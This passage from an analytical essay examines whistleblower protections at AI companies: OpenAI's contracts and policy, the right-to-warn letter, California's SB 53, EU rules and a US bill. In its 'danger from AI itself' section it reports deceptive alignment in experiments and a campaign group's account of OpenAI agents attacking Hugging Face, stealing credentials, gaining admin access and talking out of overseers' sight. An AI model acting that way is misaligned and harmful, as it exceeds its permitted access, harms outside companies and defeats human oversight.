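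The Post, citing a lawyer named Kohn, wrote that the agreements threatened staff with criminal prosecution if they reported violations of law to federal authorities. This was probably an exaggeration. The word "criminal" doesn't appear in the letter, and breaking an employment contract is normally a civil matter. The SEC can interpret a contract with no exception for regulators as an attempt to stop whistleblowing, but that is different from a threat of criminal prosecution.

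The complainants also had an incentive to make the contracts sound as bad as possible, because successful whistleblowers can collect part of any fine. It was unclear how far these rules protected staff at a company that wasn't publicly traded. One commenter suggested that OpenAI had simply used a typical Silicon Valley contract without consulting the kind of lawyers a finance company would hire. But the allegation about waived payments drew much less doubt, and it fits with the exit paperwork that OpenAI had already withdrawn. Neither provides much information about how OpenAI tested its models.

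### Evidence in OpenAI's favour

The fallback plan for GPT-4o is the most specific evidence on OpenAI's side. The representative said executives had agreed in advance to hold a model back if its tests went badly, which suggests the company didn't care only about releasing products. But they agreed to this in April 2024, the month Kokotajlo resigned, so the plan isn't evidence of how the company treated its tests in 2022 or 2023.

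In Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI's lawyers got a witness named Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's own company, xAI. TechCrunch also notes that OpenAI publishes evaluations of its models and a safety framework. But OpenAI could be more careful than xAI and still less careful than it had promised, and the signatories had addressed their requests to the whole industry.

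### The danger from AI itself

All of this could be true of a company with harmless products. But the record of harms from language models has changed since 2024, when Newton wrote that they had been more funny than terrifying and Sydney was a fair example.

One change concerns deceptive alignment, in which an advanced model pretends to behave well during testing and then pursues its own goals once people are using it. Farrow and Marantz write that this is already happening under certain experimental conditions. Experiments can't show how often it would happen in ordinary use.

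Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, describes a real-world case in which about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. The agents ran code on Hugging Face's production servers, stole internal credentials and copied private repositories. Agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research systems. By the group's account, OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement. The group also writes that OpenAI researchers later revealed that the company's agents had been communicating since 12 May on an internal message board that nobody erased until early July. The group is not neutral, but outsiders can check its account against Hugging Face's public disclosure.

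If the group is right about the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI did not notice what its agents were doing until a week had passed and an outside company had been attacked. That gives some support to Saunders's worry about how a company would handle a dangerous system.

The attack makes the signatories' warning more credible than it was when they gave it, at least the part about models acting against people's wishes. It doesn't show that Kokotajlo was right to put the chance of catastrophe at 70 per cent, and neither he nor anyone else could have been withholding it as evidence in June 2024, because it happened two years later.

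## What companies and lawmakers now require of a warning

The public learned of the India test's skipped safety review from Kokotajlo, who told a reporter what he had heard from colleagues. The fourth principle would have required companies to tolerate some disclosures of this kind when other processes had failed or didn't exist.

### The dispute over the fourth principle

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI told the signatories that they were making "a serious error", in a reply that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces. He agreed that whistleblower protections had to exist in some form, but he thought confidential information from a leading lab could be dangerous in itself, and that the signatories were asking for "carte blanche to make disclosures at will". He would have been satisfied with a request to discuss risk without confidential material.

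He also worried about trust. AI researchers had publicly discussed the chance of catastrophe for years with the support of lab leaders, and he thought the one thing they must not do was share confidential information. If safety staff reserved the right to share it, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings.

Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that her colleagues had sought her out for launch discussions, knowing that her ethical concerns could delay or stop the launch. They didn't want to launch with a serious problem, and they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience is a good counterexample to the claim that teams shut out anyone who might block a launch. But Askell was objecting inside the company, and Achiam was mainly worried about people taking information outside it. Her colleagues may have welcomed her partly because they were sure she wouldn't take information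 outside.

The signatories answered that the fourth principle was a fallback that a company could make unnecessary by handling reports properly. Saunders imagined an employee, Eve, who reports a concern anonymously under rules that give the company 30 days to respond. She hears nothing, so she talks to a journalist and reveals as little confidential information as possible. In his example of misuse, Eve ignores a working process and posts a rant on Twitter that includes intellectual property. Daniel Ziegler also argued, in Mowshowitz's summary, that the aim was to get companies to create a procedure that people would use. Hilton pointed out that the public can't tell whether a company is keeping its voluntary safety commitments, and that an employee who reveals a broken one could be fired and sued.

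The signatories didn't explain who decides that a process is inadequate or has failed. Under the letter's wording it would be the employee, at least at first. They didn't set a standard of evidence either. Saunders defined a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it, which anyone can make without evidence. Achiam was right that a lot would depend on the employee's own judgement, though "carte blanche" is an exaggeration.

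Mowshowitz took a position between the two. He supported the first three principles but thought the fourth, as written, would do more harm than good, because no promise not to retaliate would be credible and the threat of leaks would be damaging. He thought it reasonable to ask companies not to sue or blackball people who raise the alarm. He also thought that in an extreme case an employee has a duty to warn, and should break the rules and accept the consequences. But the public can rely on this only if someone well informed is willing to accept those consequences.

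In an article for CNN, Lawrence Lessig, who was representing Kokotajlo and ten other OpenAI employees, repeated the letter's point that whistleblower law protects people who report illegal activity but not people who report dangers that are legal. He wanted companies to adopt the letter's principles. Lawmakers can also make the dangerous conduct illegal, or protect reports of danger whether or not anyone has broken a law.

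### What OpenAI promises its staff

OpenAI published a three-page whistleblowing policy in October 2024. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* called it "quite general" and short on specific protections. In January 2026, OpenAI replaced it with the 13-page *Raising Concerns Policy*. The new policy protects staff who report a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern "needs to be further addressed", even if they turn out to be wrong. It doesn't protect reports they know to be false. The listed examples include noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, so someone on the rushed testing team in Hilton's hypothetical could use the policy.

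OpenAI staff can report anonymously to the Compliance team, which consults experts and may take a safety concern to senior leaders or a board committee. The team may also conclude that the right people have already made the decision. OpenAI doesn't regard this review as a formal investigation.

Employees may also go to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without telling the company. They may not go to journalists, because the policy lists media leaks as misconduct. When OpenAI published the policy, it added that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. Outside the EU, the policy's definition of personnel doesn't mention former employees, so they gain little from it.

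The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the old policy. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the new policy at least partly met eight of them and was the most comprehensive at any leading AI company. It doubted that employees could enforce the promise not to retaliate, because US technology companies usually keep the right to dismiss staff at will. It also found no way to appeal. xAI, Meta and Google DeepMind had published no policy by then. Anthropic had published one for reporting breaches of its own safety framework.

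### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), passed in September, partly answers Lessig. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Breaking a safety promise, which Hilton described in 2024 as a wrong with no outside remedy, can therefore now violate state law. Under California's general whistleblower statute, any employee may report such a violation to a government agency.

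Protection is narrower for warnings about dangers that break no law. It extends only to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, concludes that courts could read this broadly enough to include everyone who works on information security, or so narrowly that it includes only part of the safety team. Contractors, who often test models for AI companies, probably fall outside it. One critic complained in San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that lawmakers had reduced the protection to "only certain people that work in certain parts of an AI company".

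A covered employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or escaping control. The employee therefore doesn't need conclusive proof, but a moderate danger does not qualify even if it is proven. LawAI worries that this threshold will deter people from reporting, since it is very hard to estimate how many deaths a new kind of risk might cause. New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person.

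The employee may take the concern to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. LawAI thinks "federal authority" may not include members of Congress, and the law doesn't explicitly protect disclosure to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to officers and directors, except any the employee has accused.

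An employee who alleges retaliation has to show that the report contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision without the report. These burdens of proof matter because outsiders can rarely tell why a company dismissed someone. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Koch leads AIWI and is arguing for stronger protection, but the reason for a dismissal is hard to prove whoever is right about the executive's case.

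California can fine a company up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, a trivial sum for OpenAI, though the employee can also sue for damages.

### The India test under SB 53

Suppose an OpenAI employee in California hears from colleagues today, as Kokotajlo did, that a model is running in a public trial without the safety board's approval. The employee could still be protected without having seen any records, because the law requires reasonable cause and doesn't mention documents or first-hand knowledge. An account from a colleague who attends the board's meetings would be a much better reason to believe the story than an office rumour.

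The employee couldn't rely on catastrophic risk. A chatbot that behaves strangely towards users is nowhere near 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

The employee could instead report a violation of SB 53, but testing a model without approval violates that law only if OpenAI's published framework requires the approval and the model is above the computing threshold. The deployment safety board was a joint arrangement with Microsoft, so if the framework doesn't include it, skipping the board's approval might break an agreement between the companies but not the law. OpenAI could also argue that the framework's deployment rules didn't apply, because under SB 53 a developer doesn't "deploy" a model by giving a third party access mainly to evaluate it. The employee could reply that people using a search engine are customers, not evaluators.

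Another question is whether OpenAI broke the rule, since Microsoft ran the India test. SB 53 makes OpenAI responsible for following its own framework, not for everything a partner does. The employee would need some reason to think that OpenAI had not followed the framework, for example by letting the test continue after learning of it.

SB 53 therefore probably wouldn't protect an employee who reported only that a model was tested without approval. If the employee could point to the relevant passage and had reasonable grounds to think that OpenAI had violated it, California law probably would protect a report to the Attorney General, even from someone outside the safety team. It probably wouldn't protect the same person for telling the New York Times, as Kokotajlo did, and SB 53's definition of a covered employee doesn't mention former staff like him. OpenAI's own policy sets a lower bar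 for internal reports, since an employee needs only a reasonable belief that the matter needs more attention.

### Europe and the proposed US law

The EU comes closest to the fourth principle. Article 87 of its AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower directive to reports that someone has broken the Act. According to OpenAI's summary in an appendix to its policy, the directive also protects former employees, contractors and job applicants, and covers good-faith reports of possible breaches even when the law is unclear.

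The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press if they have already reported the problem and nobody took appropriate action in time, if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if going to the authorities would risk retaliation or the destruction of evidence. Saunders's Eve, who waited 30 days and heard nothing, has a similar case, though the legal deadline might be longer than her company's. These conditions answer part of Achiam's objection, because the employee doesn't decide alone whether the process failed. But the directive doesn't help an OpenAI researcher employed in San Francisco.

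In May 2025, three Republican and three Democratic U.S. senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger". They would have to reasonably believe what they reported, but the danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of lives. They could report to a regulator, law enforcement, a member of Congress or a manager. Someone who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights.

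The bill would have let Kokotajlo report the India test to Congress after he left, but only if he reasonably believed that it involved a substantial and specific danger or broke federal law. The bill wouldn't have covered his interview with Roose.

The U.S. Senate referred the bill to its health and labour committee on the day senators introduced it. Legisletter's bill tracker, *S. 1792*, showed no further action by June 2026, although 22 groups had written to the committee's chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. That month two of the sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this its best chance of a vote. Congress was still deciding what to include in the defence bill on 3 December 2026, according to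 The Washington Sun, so the protections were not yet law. If they don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

California's law may also change. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. If the final text covers SB 53's whistleblower protections, employees in California could lose them whether or not Congress passes a good replacement.

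### What the signatories have and haven't got

| Request | OpenAI's policy | SB 53 | EU directive | US bill (not law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No ban on risk-related criticism, no threat to vested equity | Bans retaliation for good-faith reports; doesn't mention nondisparagement | Bans contracts that block protected reports, not all nondisparagement agreements | Protects reports of breaches, not criticism in general | Bans retaliation for protected reports; no contract can waive this |
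| 2. Anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent body | Anonymous line to Compliance, which may involve the board | Anonymous internal channel with reports to directors; Attorney General separately | Internal reports and public authorities | Protects reports to officials but requires no anonymous channel |
| 3. Open public criticism that protects trade secrets | Encourages internal debate; treats media leaks as misconduct | No explicit protection | Only under the conditions for public disclosure | No |
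| 4. Publishing confidential information as a last resort | Only where EU law applies | No | Yes, under set conditions | No |

OpenAI had already agreed to most of the first request when the letter came out, but it did so voluntarily. None of these rules would clearly stop another AI company from asking departing staff not to make general criticisms of it.

None of them creates the independent organisation that the letter's second principle calls for either. Employees can go to their company or to the government, and the government may not be able to do much. LawAI points out that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company hasn't broken the law. The signatories were concerned about dangers that a company can create without breaking the law.

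American employees still have no general protection for giving the public the details that Newton wanted. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law. Starting in 2027, the Attorney General must publish yearly summaries of the reports, containing only anonymised, aggregated information. These may show that staff at AI companies have sent warnings, but not which companies the warnings were about or how good the evidence was.
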